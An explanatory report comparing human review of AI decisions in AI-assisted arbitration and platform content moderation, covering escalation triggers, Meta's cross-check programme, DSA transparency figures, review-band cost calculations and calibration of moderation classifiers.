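# Human Review of AI Decisions in Arbitration and Content Moderation

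## What human review means in the two settings

Human review of AI decisions means that a person examines what an AI system has decided or proposed and has the power to change it. This is called human-in-the-loop review if the person acts before the decision takes effect, and review after the fact if the person acts later, through an appeal or an audit. Arbitration and content moderation use these two forms in very different proportions. Arbitration is a private substitute for a court case, and AI systems have begun to write draft awards, which are proposed decisions that have no legal force until a human arbitrator issues them. Content moderation is the policing of what people post on online platforms, and on some of the largest platforms software now carries out most removals alone.

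If a building subcontractor claims that a main contractor has not paid a bill, the two firms can agree to bring the dispute to the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit US body that administers private disputes. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, both sides file their documents online, and the AI system summarises their claims and evidence for them to comment on. It then writes a draft award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, which becomes an award only when the arbitrator signs it. The two firms never see the draft, according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, so they cannot tell how much of it the arbitrator changed. As of March 2026, the procedure had not yet produced an award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026)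 by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

The second case is real. On 18 May 2026 a TikTok user posted a video, and TikTok removed it the same day in 29 European countries. TikTok acted on its own initiative, detected the video by automated means and described the decision as "fully automated" in its notice, which appears in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026). TikTok gave misinformation as the ground and quoted its general misinformation rule, but did not describe the video in the notice. Unless the uploader appealed or TikTok picked the video for a quality check, no person would have looked at the decision.

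### Arbitration and content moderation

Parties to an arbitration agree, often in a contract signed long before any dispute, that a neutral person outside the courts will decide their case. Gabriel and Latzel explain in *AI-Assisted Arbitrators* that an arbitrator, unlike a mediator, has the authority to issue a decision, called an award, that is binding and widely enforceable. Courts can cancel an award (known as annulment, setting aside or, in the United States, vacatur) on only a few grounds. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the US statute of 1925, the arbitrator must have exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or shown bias, according to David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and Horton doubts that even a citation invented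 by an AI system would be enough on its own to cancel an award.

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules, and the law, on what users post. A platform may remove a post, reduce its reach or suspend the account behind it. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform to tell users what it has decided and why.

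### The places a person can occupy

"Human oversight" can refer to at least six different jobs.

A person can decide with AI help. Arbitrators who use AI mostly work this way, using it to search documents or summarise the file. Mondaq's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence For Its View On Legal Issues?* distinguishes asking AI to find authorities on limitation clauses, which resembles ordinary legal research, from asking it a question such as "Is the claimant entitled to damages?", which amounts to asking it to do the judging. A moderator who judges a post after software has flagged it also decides with AI help.

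In other arrangements, the AI system proposes a decision and a person approves it before it takes effect. The AAA's procedure works this way. So does aiADR, a service for small claims that the Canadian provider ADR Chambers (2026) launched in August, in which a human arbitrator confirms that the system's reasoning is sound before the parties receive the award. Gabriel and Latzel call this a supervised AI arbitrator, as opposed to an autonomous one, which would write and issue the award without human involvement. In content moderation, people seldom approve the AI's decisions in advance. Meta's *How technology detects violations* describes most of the company's removals as automatic, often occurring before anyone has seen the post.

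Content moderation uses escalation, which means sending a case from an automated step, or from a junior reviewer, to a person with more authority or expertise. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a system in which one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. Arbitration has little equivalent, though the AAA can take a dispute off its AI platform when the case is unsuitable, for example because it involves more than two parties.

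People also hear appeals. These are routine on platforms, where users complain to the platform first and, in the EU, can then go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content its reviewers are supposed to judge. Arbitration normally offers no appeal on the merits. Under the AAA's rules, the parties have ten business days to ask for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and the arbitrator may not reopen the decision itself. Gabriel and Latzel would add an appeal to a human arbitrator for awards that an AI system issues alone.

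Auditing differs from all of this because it estimates how often the system errs. Reviewers take an audit sample, a set of decisions drawn at random, and judge them again. Large platforms do similar checks. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment and evaluates it continuously afterwards. In arbitration, outsiders have almost nothing to sample because proceedings are confidential and AI-drafted awards are few. The AAA relies on an internal committee to oversee its model's outputs.

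Finally, people write the rules that a system applies and prepare the examples from which it learns. Meta's policy staff do this for its Community Standards. The AAA trained its system on past construction awards and on examples that experts labelled. The people who do this work influence every later decision without seeing the individual cases.

### Counting errors

A moderation system can make two kinds of error. A wrongful removal, or false positive, occurs when the platform takes down or penalises content that broke no rule. A missed violation, or false negative, occurs when the platform leaves up content that broke a rule. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 posts.

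| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 15 | 10 (wrongful removals) | 25 |
| Left up | 5 (missed violations) | 970 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks a rule, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of removed items that break a rule, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system removes, here 15 of 20, or 75%. When violations are rare, overall accuracy is close to useless as a description of a moderation system. The system in the table handles 985 of 1,000 posts correctly, but two in five of its removals are wrong, and software that never removed anything would get 980 right.

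Published figures need the same care. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". This is a claim about precision, so it doesn't show how many violations stayed up. Its reliability also depends on who checked the decisions and how they chose which ones to check. TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, around 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The 0.5% includes wrongful removals and leaves out missed violations, so it doesn't measure prevalence. In the table, for example, the platform removes 2.5% of posts although only 2% break a rule.

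Arbitration has no ready equivalent of these measures. An award can be wrong about the facts, the law or the sum, but each dispute is different, and there is no large set of similar cases with agreed answers to score it against.

### How the settings differ

Content moderation involves far more decisions than arbitration. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, or roughly eight million every two weeks, as Social Media Today reported from the company's DSA disclosure. Software made 94.1% of those removals without human review. If the previous half-year's precision of 97.6% still held, more than two million removals were wrong. Across the EU, platforms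 filed 3.8 billion decisions in 180 days with the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 43% of them fully automated. This total is harder to interpret because, as Maynard's analysis found, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of entries, and almost all of those are delisted products rather than posts.

One error in an arbitration award can cost a party the whole sum in dispute, and few people would pay $2,500 to file a trivial claim. Wrongly removing a video usually does its author far less harm. But losing an account can ruin a small business, and a missed scam harms people who had no part in the decision. Meta (2026) is moving other enforcement work to AI but says that people will keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, including appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

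Mistakes in moderation are also easier to undo. A platform can restore removed content with little effort, whereas the loser of an arbitration has to persuade a court that one of the few grounds for annulment applies. In the DSA's first two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. This overturn rate doesn't apply to moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to contest. Reinstatement also doesn't repair everything. For example, a video about an election is worth little to its author if it comes back after the vote.

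The source of authority also differs. An arbitrator's power comes from the two parties' agreement, and Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* connects this with non-delegation, the rule that an arbitrator must personally make the decision the parties entrusted to them. Under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the tribunal or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. The AAA's new procedure makes the arbitrator's appointment somewhat less personal, since the AI system selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, although a party can object and have that arbitrator replaced. A content moderator has no such personal mandate. Users accept a company's terms, and the company decides who or what applies them.

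Together, these differences explain the practice in each setting. A person can check every arbitration award because there are few of them and the filing fee covers the arbitrator's pay. Checking is important because a mistake is hard to undo once the award is issued. The award may also be worthless without human sign-off. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that its enforceability under the Federal Arbitration Act would be questionable.

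TikTok reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU. Each would have had to judge about 200 more posts per working day to approve every automated removal of early 2026 in advance. A rich company could perhaps pay for that, but harmful posts would stay visible while they awaited review. Reviewing every upload would be much harder. If the 175 million videos removed were 0.5% of TikTok's uploads worldwide, users uploaded about 35 billion in three months. All the missed violations are among the 99.5% that stayed up, and people can find them only through software, user reports or samples.

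### Three reasons for keeping people

One reason for human review is to reduce errors. An arbitrator who rewrites a faulty draft, or a moderator who restores a post that broke no rule, improves on the AI system's result. The American Arbitration Association says its arbitrators are responsible for detecting and correcting deficiencies before they issue the award. The strength of this reason depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes and how often they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

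People also measure errors. The table of 1,000 posts assumes that somebody knows which 20 break a rule. On real platforms, that knowledge comes largely from human reviewers, whose judgment is the standard for evaluating the software. Measuring errors requires a random sample and careful reviewers, and it can succeed without changing the outcome of any case.

The remaining reason for human review is entitlement. Parties or users may have a right to a human decision-maker whatever the error rates are. In arbitration this right comes from the parties' agreement and the arbitrator's duty not to delegate the decision, while platform users must rely on legislation. A party with this right could object to an award that no person had considered, even if every finding was correct. Entitlement also changes which cases are reviewed. A platform that wants to reduce errors will send reviewers the cases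 where its software is weakest, and one that wants to measure errors will have them review a random sample. But a person with a right to a human decision can insist on one in their own case, however easy it is.

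## How a moderation pipeline sends cases to people

Suppose a user in Lisbon uploads a forty-second video of one man beating another outside a bar. The Portuguese caption names the attacker's street and invites readers to visit him. The post could be a witness's plea for help, local news or a call for revenge. On a large platform it passes through a series of checks, most of them automatic, and a human reviewer sees it only if one of them sends it on. Platforms order these checks differently and can run several at once, so the sequence below is a simplified composite.

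### From upload to police referral

The platform first compares the file with databases of known illegal material, mostly images of child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. Software reduces the video to a short code, called a hash, and looks for an identical or very similar code in the database. If it finds one, the platform can remove the upload at once, since somebody has already judged the original. Matching can't detect new material and can miss heavily edited copies. If a harmless image enters the database by accident, the platform will remove it wherever users post it. The Lisbon video is new, so it produces no match.

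The post then goes to classifiers, models that have learned from past decisions to recognise a particular kind of violation. Each classifier processes the picture, sound and text and produces a confidence score, its estimate of how likely the post is to break a rule. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the platform acts without human review. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) described software that could remove near-certain violations and ranked less certain ones for human reviewers. Classifiers often misjudge context, since the same footage can be used to celebrate an attack or to report it. Suppose the violence classifier gives the Lisbon video 0.6, while the incitement classifier, whose training data contained few threats phrased as invitations, gives it 0.2.

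Some platforms now add a large language model (LLM), which can read the written rule alongside the post and return a verdict with reasons. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends that LLMs settle easy cases quickly and prepare hard ones for a person, for example by identifying the relevant clause of the rules. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, Meta plans to rely less on outside contractors as it deploys new LLM tools, which by its own comparison catch scams, celebrity impersonation and sexual solicitation better than its older methods. An LLM can fail because it lacks evidence, such as when it receives the transcript but not the picture, or because the rule is unclear. It can also give a persuasive reason for a wrong verdict. In the Lisbon case, it might report that it cannot tell whether the caption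 is a threat.

The post then enters the general review queue. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that software sends each case to reviewers with suitable language skills and subject knowledge. The reviewer can leave the post up, apply a penalty or pass it on. The reasons for a reviewer's mistake can be hard to find. In one case before the Oversight Board, the body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, two human reviewers removed a post that the rules allowed as reporting on a dangerous organisation. Meta could not explain why, because its moderators don't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation.

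Specialist teams receive the cases that general reviewers cannot settle. At Meta, some rules require so much context that only these teams may apply them. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* explained in 2022 that they can also leave up a post that breaks a rule if the post is newsworthy or if removing it would defeat the rule's purpose. Their weaknesses are slowness and a lack of local knowledge. One such team at Meta had no language or regional expertise of its own and relied on colleagues' translations, which could easily lose the threat in a caption like the one from Lisbon.

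If the specialists conclude that someone's life is in danger, the platform may have to tell the police. The DSA requires hosting services to do so when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. US companies send reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to investigators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million such reports in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 28,000 a day. Over two million of them were about shared or re-shared photos and videos. Meta has promised that people will have a key role in reports to law enforcement, but at this volume they can hardly read every file closely. A poor report wastes investigators' time, and a wrong one can put an innocent person under suspicion.

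### What triggers escalation

The simplest trigger for human review is a middling confidence score. A platform can set two thresholds and have a person decide every case whose score falls between them, a range known as the review band. This catches both wrongful removals and missed violations, but only those with scores in that range.

Severity can justify human review even at a low score. A post with a 5% chance of being a suicide threat warrants review, while one with a 5% chance of being spam does not. Review in such severe cases is meant to avoid missing a violation. When a penalty is irreversible, wrongful enforcement is the greater concern, because a user whose account is closed can lose years of contacts and business. Meta told the Oversight Board that disabling an account after repeated violations prompts a second review. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*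 still records due-process concerns about how the company closes accounts. In its first ruling on the subject, the Board called for fair appeals and clear information, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

Disagreement between models can expose an error that neither model's own score would reveal. If a classifier gives the Lisbon caption a score of 0.2 and an LLM labels it a threat, at least one of them is wrong. The check is weaker if the two models were trained on the same data, since they may make the same mistakes. Meta applies a similar idea to its human reviewers. *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes Dynamic Multi Review, a system in which Meta sends some cases back for further review until a majority agrees, and asks for more reviews when a post has many views or could do serious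 harm.

Unfamiliar content needs human review because a model's score is unreliable when the training data contained nothing like the post. A new slang term for a drug, or footage from a war that began yesterday, may get an unjustifiably low score. Platforms can search for posts that differ sharply from past examples, but this will miss old words used with new meanings.

Errors do more harm when a post is spreading fast, though they are no more likely. A missed violation does more damage if a million people see it than if ten do, and mistakenly removing an important news video does more damage if many people would have watched it. Platforms therefore have reason to check a viral post even if they would have left the same post alone on a small account.

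User reports bring in violations that the software scored too low. They are also unreliable, because people report opinions they dislike and sometimes organise to get an opponent removed. Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on reports, many of them about minor or plainly harmless posts. Its software can now handle a report on its own, including by taking no action, so users cannot assume that a person will look at what they report.

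Legal duties also add cases, regardless of classifier scores. Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. These notices can catch illegal content that the platform's classifiers may never have learned to find because it breaks none of the platform's own rules. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Snapchat says it reviews all trusted flagger notices without automated means. Users' appeals add further cases after a decision.

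### The order of the queue

When several triggers feed one queue, the platform has to choose which cases reviewers see first. Meta uses three main factors: how much harm the content could do, how quickly it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta doesn't say how it weights them, but a simple example can multiply them together. Suppose the Lisbon video has a 0.6 chance of violating a rule, 50,000 expected views and a severity of 8 on a ten-point scale. Its priority is then 240,000. A spam post with a 0.95 chance, 100,000 expected views and a severity of 1 has a priority of 95,000, so reviewers see it later even though it is much more likely to be a violation.

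Ranking by predicted reach protects the public better than it protects individuals, unless the platform treats direct threats as a separate category with its own reviewers. A threat that thirty people will see, with a 0.9 chance of violating a rule and the same severity of 8, scores only 216, even though the small audience does little to reduce the harm to the person it targets.

The ranking matters most when there is too much to review. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and reviewers can handle 800, the backlog grows by 200 a day, and reviewers may never reach the lowest-ranked cases. The platform can hire more reviewers, narrow the review band or let cases expire. An expired case needs a default outcome, which then decides the case without human review.

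In Meta's general system for second reviews, software selects posts that Meta has marked for removal, possibly by mistake, and queues them for a reviewer while they stay online. If no reviewer reaches a post within two to four days, Meta removes it. When the Oversight Board examined the system in 2022, reviewers were deciding that about 70% to 80% of the posts they reached should stay up. The rate among expired cases may have been lower, since reviewers presumably worked through the highest-ranked ones first. Still, the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of posts that its own software had flagged as possible mistakes.

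### Cross-check: escalation by author

That queue is one half of a programme called cross-check, which Meta started in 2013. The other half selects posts by who posted them. Meta keeps lists of politicians, news publishers, celebrities, large advertisers, human rights defenders and others whose posts it doesn't want to remove by mistake. When the software or a reviewer marks a post from a listed account for removal, the post normally stays up until more people have reviewed it.

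Meta justified the programme by the scale of its moderation. It told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would produce a million mistakes a day. A mistake that silences a head of government or a war reporter affects far more people than most mistakes do. Meta also said that it considered its business interests and preferred to leave up some violations from listed accounts because of the "perception of censorship".

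A post from a listed account could go through up to five reviews. After the initial finding of a violation, a regional team examined the post, and if that team agreed, a specialist team reviewed it. Only the specialists could authorise removal. They could also bring in policy, legal and communications staff, and in rare cases the company's global leadership. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

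This design favours leaving posts up, even when every reviewer is careful. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears one violating post in ten, independently of the others. Then 19% of violating posts stay up after two human reviews, and 34% after four. The programme accepts more missed violations to guard against wrongful removals for a selected group of authors.

Delays made this trade-off worse. Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for content from the United States and about 17 for content from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta acknowledged that a post gets most of its views soon after it is posted, so much of the harm from a violating post was done before the decision. In a case the Wall Street Journal uncovered in 2021, a football star posted a video showing intimate images of another person without that person's consent.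 It drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it, a delay the company blamed on a backlog.

The Oversight Board accepted the need for some such system but rejected much of this one. It objected that business value largely determined who received protection, and that ordinary users had little chance of reaching reviewers who could apply the full rules. Its most damaging criticism was that Meta had not shown that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta pointed to its overturn rate, here the share of initial findings that the second review reversed, which ranged from 30% to 90% for listed accounts. A high rate could mean that cross-check was protecting harmless posts from wrongful removal, but it could equally mean that its reviewers were lenient towards important people. Only a fresh judgment of the same posts, by reviewers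 who did not know who had posted them, could show which explanation was right.

Meta agreed to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts. It also agreed not to delay all action on potentially severe violations, and said it already removed some of them while review was pending. It promised to separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons where possible. But it refused to let users apply for protection, to mark most listed accounts publicly or to tell people who report a post that special procedures apply. It argued that disclosure would help bad actors target the accounts or game the system. That is a fair reason to keep an endangered dissident's name private, but it is less convincing for a large advertiser or a government ministry already known to be prominent.

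In April 2024 Meta renamed the list-based half but kept the two-part structure. Meta says in its public description, updated in November 2024, that the general ranking system accounts for most reviews and that the company audits its lists yearly. The page still uses an October 2021 count of about 660,000 listed users and entities and gives no decision times, so readers can't use it to check whether the delays have shrunk.

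### Errors made with high confidence

Cross-check gives a second review to some posts that the software classified with high confidence. Ordinary confidence-based routing sends people only the posts with scores in the review band, so they don't see the errors that classifiers make with high confidence. If the incitement and violence classifiers had both given the Lisbon caption about 0.02, the post would have stayed up without human review. If a classifier had given a news report about the same attack 0.99, the system would have removed the report, also without human review.

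Even well-calibrated scores lead to some wrongful removals. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 98% of posts scored 0.98 break a rule. The other 2% don't, so 100 million automatic removals at that score would include about two million mistakes. Poor calibration and software faults cause more. Meta reports that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025. According to the same page, wrongful removals were below 0.1% of all content that users produced in the previous quarter. Users produced hundreds of billions of items, so even a rate of 0.05% would mean 50 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Because the percentage is a share of everything posted, it is of little use for judging how often removals are mistaken.

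In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, tested whether a second, simpler model can predict when an LLM's moderation verdict is wrong. They used nine LLMs, 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Each LLM had to answer with one number: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive, or 3 if the rule was inconclusive. The second model estimated the chance that the verdict was correct from the probabilities behind this answer, the confidence the LLM reported when asked, and any answer of 2 or 3. If that chance was too low, the case went to a person.

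On the English texts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the cheapest simple rule looked only at the gap between the two most probable answers. It escalated 331 of about 900 cases. The second model escalated 148 and cut the estimated cost from $132 to $38. The saving is real, but the published scores allow a closer look at where it came from:

| GPT-4o mini, English texts | Simple rule | Second model |
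|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a person | 331 | 148 |
| LLM errors among them (of 150) | 117 | 105 |
| Correct verdicts reviewed needlessly | 214 | 43 |
| LLM errors that no person saw | 33 | 45 |

The error counts are derived from the paper's accuracy measures and escalation totals. By these counts, the second model saved money by sparing people needless reviews but let slightly more errors through. It could do much worse on the videos. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it escalated only 20 of roughly 290 videos, and the same arithmetic suggests it caught 8 of 45 errors. The estimated cost was $40, compared with $42 for trusting the LLM every time.

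These results depend on Bachar and colleagues' assumption that a human review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error, whose cost they estimated from lost customers. A platform that considered a missed death threat as costly as a thousand reviews would escalate far more cases. The LLMs also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give more useful signals.

An LLM's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Earlier studies that Bachar and colleagues survey found it badly calibrated and sensitive to the wording of the question. Still, leaving it out of the second model raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Having the LLM reason step by step before it answered made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate. A reviewer should therefore not take a long explanation as a sign that the verdict is reliable.

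Answers 2 and 3 may be more useful in practice than a single score because they suggest where to send a case. If a video is ambiguous, more evidence or a senior reviewer can help. If the rule doesn't cover the case, the people who write the rules need to see it, because moderators could only guess. But an LLM that is confidently wrong will give neither answer. Finding those errors takes information from outside the model, such as a user's report, an appeal or a random sample of posts that nobody had reason to doubt.

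### How much people see

Many figures on automation have been published, but they are hard to compare. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million decisions that eight social media platforms filed in the DSA Transparency Database for the second half of 2025. Their sample excludes the shopping services that dominate the database's overall totals. They compared the entries with the platforms' reports for the same period, which were the first to follow a common EU format. The precision and recall figures in the table come from the platforms themselves.

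| Platform | Decisions filed | Automation according to the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partly automated | 96% | 93% |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated | 97% | 73% |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none | 99.8% | 98.7% |

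TikTok's share is the most believable, because its entries roughly match its report on automation. Meta's entries for Facebook and Instagram contain no fully automated decisions, although its own reports describe extensive automation. Pinterest also reports far more full automation than its entries show. X marked nearly all its entries as free of automation but made most of those decisions on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X also reported about 21 million removals and other measures, taken on its own initiative, that are missing from the database. An average across the eight platforms would therefore mostly reflect how each company fills in the form.

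The accuracy figures need similar caution. A recall of 52% would mean that Facebook's automated systems miss almost half of the violations they are supposed to find, presumably including many with scores too low to alert anyone. YouTube reports a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap large enough to suggest that the two numbers measure different things.

Platforms also report how many moderators they have for each language, but these counts are also hard to interpret. YouTube lists 6,024 moderators as not tied to a particular language and gives no context for the figure. Meta describes all its moderators as proficient in English, with 4% working only in English. X lists slightly more English speakers than moderators. Someone who speaks three languages can be counted three times, so adding up the counts overstates the workforce. Meta also uses its Spanish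 and Portuguese reviewers for posts from outside the EU. The reported number of Portuguese speakers is therefore an upper limit on how many are available to review the video from Lisbon, since they may be reviewing posts from Brazil.

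## How error rates set the amount of human review

The number of posts that need human review depends on the software's error rates and on where the platform sets its thresholds. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, and 0.5% of them, or 50,000, break a rule. One classifier scores every post, and people review those that score between a low and a high threshold, called the review band.

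### From error rates to reviewer hours

At the low threshold, the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts, those that break no rule, that score above the threshold. The platform receives 9.95 million harmless posts a day, so 99,500 of them score above the low threshold. At the high threshold, recall falls to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.02%.

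| Invented platform, one day | Above the low threshold | Above the high threshold | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 47,500 | 35,000 | 12,500 |
| Harmless posts | 99,500 | 1,990 | 97,510 |
| Total | 147,000 | 36,990 | 110,010 |
| Share that violate | 32% | 95% | 11% |

At one minute per post, the review band takes about 1,830 hours a day. If a reviewer can judge posts for six hours per shift, the platform needs roughly 305 reviewers on duty every day, and they spend 89% of their time on harmless posts.

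The platform could avoid this expense by using a single threshold, but it would then wrongly remove 99,500 posts a day with the low one or miss 15,000 violations with the high one. With both thresholds and reviewers who made no mistakes, it would wrongly remove 1,990 posts and miss 2,500 violations.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and the rarity of violations increases the share of their removals that are wrong, as it does for the software. If they misjudge 5% of the posts in the band, they leave up 625 violations and remove 4,876 harmless posts, more than twice as many as the software wrongly removes. Those harmless posts make up 29% of all the posts the reviewers remove.

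The workload depends far more on the false-positive rate at the low threshold than on the number of violations. Doubling the number of violating posts would grow the band by only 11%, while halving that false-positive rate would shrink it by 45%. Prevalence affects precision more than it affects workload. For a rule that only 0.1% of posts break, the same classifier's automatic removals would be 78% correct instead of 95%, so a platform can't use the same threshold for common and rare violations.

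Real classifiers can do much worse than the invented one. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets drawn from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, largely because the classifiers also gave high scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, an LLM, reached high recall only at very low precision.

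The classifiers were still useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. To find about half of the hateful posts at that rate on a platform with 10 million posts a day, reviewers would have to read 320,000 posts a day, which would take more than 5,300 hours.

### When a review is worth its cost

A platform can use error rates to work out how much human review a pair of thresholds requires. To set the thresholds, it also needs to know how serious each kind of mistake is.

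Suppose a post has a probability p of breaking a rule. If the platform leaves it up, the expected cost is p × M, where M is the cost of a missed violation. If the platform removes it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × W, where W is the cost of a wrongful removal. Without a reviewer, the best the platform can do is choose the cheaper of the two. A review costs R in working time, and the reviewer makes the wrong decision in a share h of cases. The platform should therefore send the post to a person when:

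min(p × M, (1 − p) × W) > R + h × (p × M + (1 − p) × W)

The rule builds on C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the reject option, which lets a classifier withhold a decision when the risk of error is too high. The rule's last term adds the reviewer's own mistakes.

Take M = 10, W = 5, R = 1 and h = 5%. At p = 0.1, leaving the post up costs 1.0 and a review costs 1.28, so the post should stay up without one. At p = 0.4, the cheaper automatic decision is removal, at 3.0, while a review costs 1.35. At p = 0.9, removal costs only 0.5 and a review would be a waste. Setting the two sides of the rule equal gives the exact limits of the band:

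| Reviewers' error rate | Lower limit of the band | Upper limit of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 35% | No band | No band |

A review is most valuable at p = 1/3, where leaving the post up and removing it have the same expected loss. If reviewers err 35% of the time, even that review isn't worth its cost, and the platform would do better to let the software decide everything. Unreliable reviewers therefore weaken the case for human review even if they cost no more than good ones.

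By the same rule, the invented platform reviews too much. Posts in its review band have an 11% chance of violating on average, which is below the lower limit of 13%. At these costs, reviewing the whole band costs about 140,600 a day, including the reviewers' mistakes, while leaving all of those posts up would cost 125,000. Review is worth its cost only for the higher-scoring posts in the band.

If a missed death threat is assigned a harm of 1,000 instead of 10, the band for human review runs from about 0.001 to 0.07. This band may well contain more posts than before, since most posts score near zero. Above 0.07, removing the post at once does the least expected harm, because reviewers clear one real threat in twenty, and the expected harm from those misses exceeds that from wrongful removals. The platform would then automatically delete some posts that have a 93% chance of being harmless.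 A company that finds this unacceptable has set W, the harm assigned to a wrongful removal, too low.

All these numbers depend on the score being a true probability and on reviewers erring equally often whatever the value of p. The second assumption may not hold, because posts that confuse a classifier often confuse people too, and reviewers who see the machine's verdict may copy it.

A badly placed band can cost more than having no reviewers. In the English-text test by Bachar and colleagues, the simple rule for GPT-4o mini cost $132, while trusting the LLM every time would have cost $127. The second model, which predicts the LLM's errors, cost $38, but this figure is too low because of how the formula counts errors. The formula charges for errors that nobody catches, but it also subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches, which it never charged for. Under this formula, a system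 that escalated all 150 errors and nothing else would cost about minus $46.

Counting only reviews and missed errors, the total cost is roughly $120 with the second model and more than $200 with the simple rule. The second model hardly improves on having no review, because a review is assumed to cost 64% as much as an error. At that price, even a perfect reviewer is worth consulting only when the LLM has at least a 64% chance of being wrong.

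### When the score is not a true probability

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 300 of every 1,000 posts scored 0.3 break the platform's rules. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group a model's decisions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

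*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration error in six open-weight, general-purpose LLMs, using about 1,400 English items from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, with average errors ranging from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's error was uneven. It was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items but had an error of 0.73 on harmless ones, 85% of which it flagged.

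Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce calibration error. It converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), divides by a number called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of posts with known answers. Hu's six models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

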